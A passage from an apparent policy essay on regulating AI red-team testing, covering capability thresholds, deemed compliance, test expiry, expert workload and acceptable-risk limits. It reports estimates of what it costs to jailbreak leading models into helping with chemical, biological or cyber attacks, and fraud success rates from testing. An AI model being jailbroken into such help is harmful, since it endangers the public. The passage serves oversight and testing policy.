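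| Release decision | The developer's | The developer's, under a plan fixed in advance | The regulator may delay it |

The heavier duties in the right-hand column should apply before a model reaches the danger level, since tests can underestimate its abilities. If version 5.0 solves half of the hacking challenges that take an expert five hours, it passes the company's four-hour threshold and those duties begin. At eight hours, METR's template also calls for identity checks on customers who want advanced hacking help, monitoring for misuse and strong protection against theft of the model.

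Many new models probably already belong in that column. METR presumes that a model has reached the biological danger level if it performs about as well on the relevant tests as Claude Opus 4 or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, both released in 2025. A large company might try to qualify for the lighter duties by releasing its model through a tiny subsidiary, so the regulator should count the staff and revenue of the whole group.

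### How the text can tighten

A new test method could begin with a trial year, in which developers report their results but can't fail. The regulator would learn whether two teams get similar answers from the same model and what the test costs. It could then publish the method as agreed practice and treat any developer that follows it as complying with clauses 3 and 4, an arrangement called deemed compliance. Developers could use a different method if they showed that it was at least as good. A developer should lose the protection of deemed compliance if it knows that the agreed method misses a danger in its own model. Otherwise, developers would have a reason to keep using a test they knew was inadequate.

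One candidate for a trial is a test that estimates what an attack costs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the research group FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions, estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimated costs differed by a factor of more than 100. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the team found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000.

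A regulator could spend a year publishing estimates of what it costs to get past each model's safeguards, then set a minimum cost that most developers already meet and raise it as safeguards improve. Each estimate covers only the attacks that the red team tried, and the cost can fall sharply once somebody publishes a cheaper attack. The regulator would therefore need to update the attacks used in testing more often than it updates the minimum.

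A method should expire before its two years are up if its benchmark questions leak, a reason Paskov and colleagues note. It should also expire early if every model passes the test, including models that experts can still break by other means.

### Does this ask too much?

Paskov and colleagues warn that standards create extra work for evaluators. Too much of it could keep newcomers out of a field already short of people, and leave testers less time to experiment with better methods. The clauses add plans, logs, grades and signatures to almost everything a red team does.

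The total demand for experts looks manageable. If 12 developers each had two major releases a year, at 80 expert-days each, they would need 1,920 days, or about nine people working full time. Some specialists, such as virologists who know how to attack models, would be scarcer, and the work could grow many times over for models near a dangerous capability. Delay may cost more than testing. In the earlier example, the £3 million of lost sales is nearly 40 times the £80,000 for experts. A regulator that wants to reduce the burden should therefore answer quickly before it considers cutting the hours experts spend attacking models.

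### Does it ask too little?

In Tech Policy Press, the Berkeley team called for mandatory standards that include criteria for unacceptable risk, and for regulators with the authority and resources to enforce them. The eleven clauses set such a criterion only at grade 4. For fraud, the company chose its own limit of 5 per cent, and the victims had no say in whether the resulting risk was acceptable. Version 4.1 passed, but if fraudsters start 100,000 conversations a month and succeed at the same rate as in the test, with 20 confirmed cases in 3,000, they will get nearly 700 usable scams a month.

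Passing could also give customers and ministers a false sense of security, which Paskov and colleagues consider one of the main ways standards can backfire. The experts' 100 hours on biology are much weaker evidence than a crash test, and the public may not notice the difference.

The objection is strongest for harms that could kill many people, because a company shouldn't decide for itself how much of that risk is acceptable. For those harms, the regulator should set the limit and be able to refuse a release, even though it will be judging from incomplete tests. For fraud, companies' success rates are still too hard to compare to justify a common limit. The regulator could begin by requiring that a developer's limit for each new model be no higher than its limit for the previous one on the same test.
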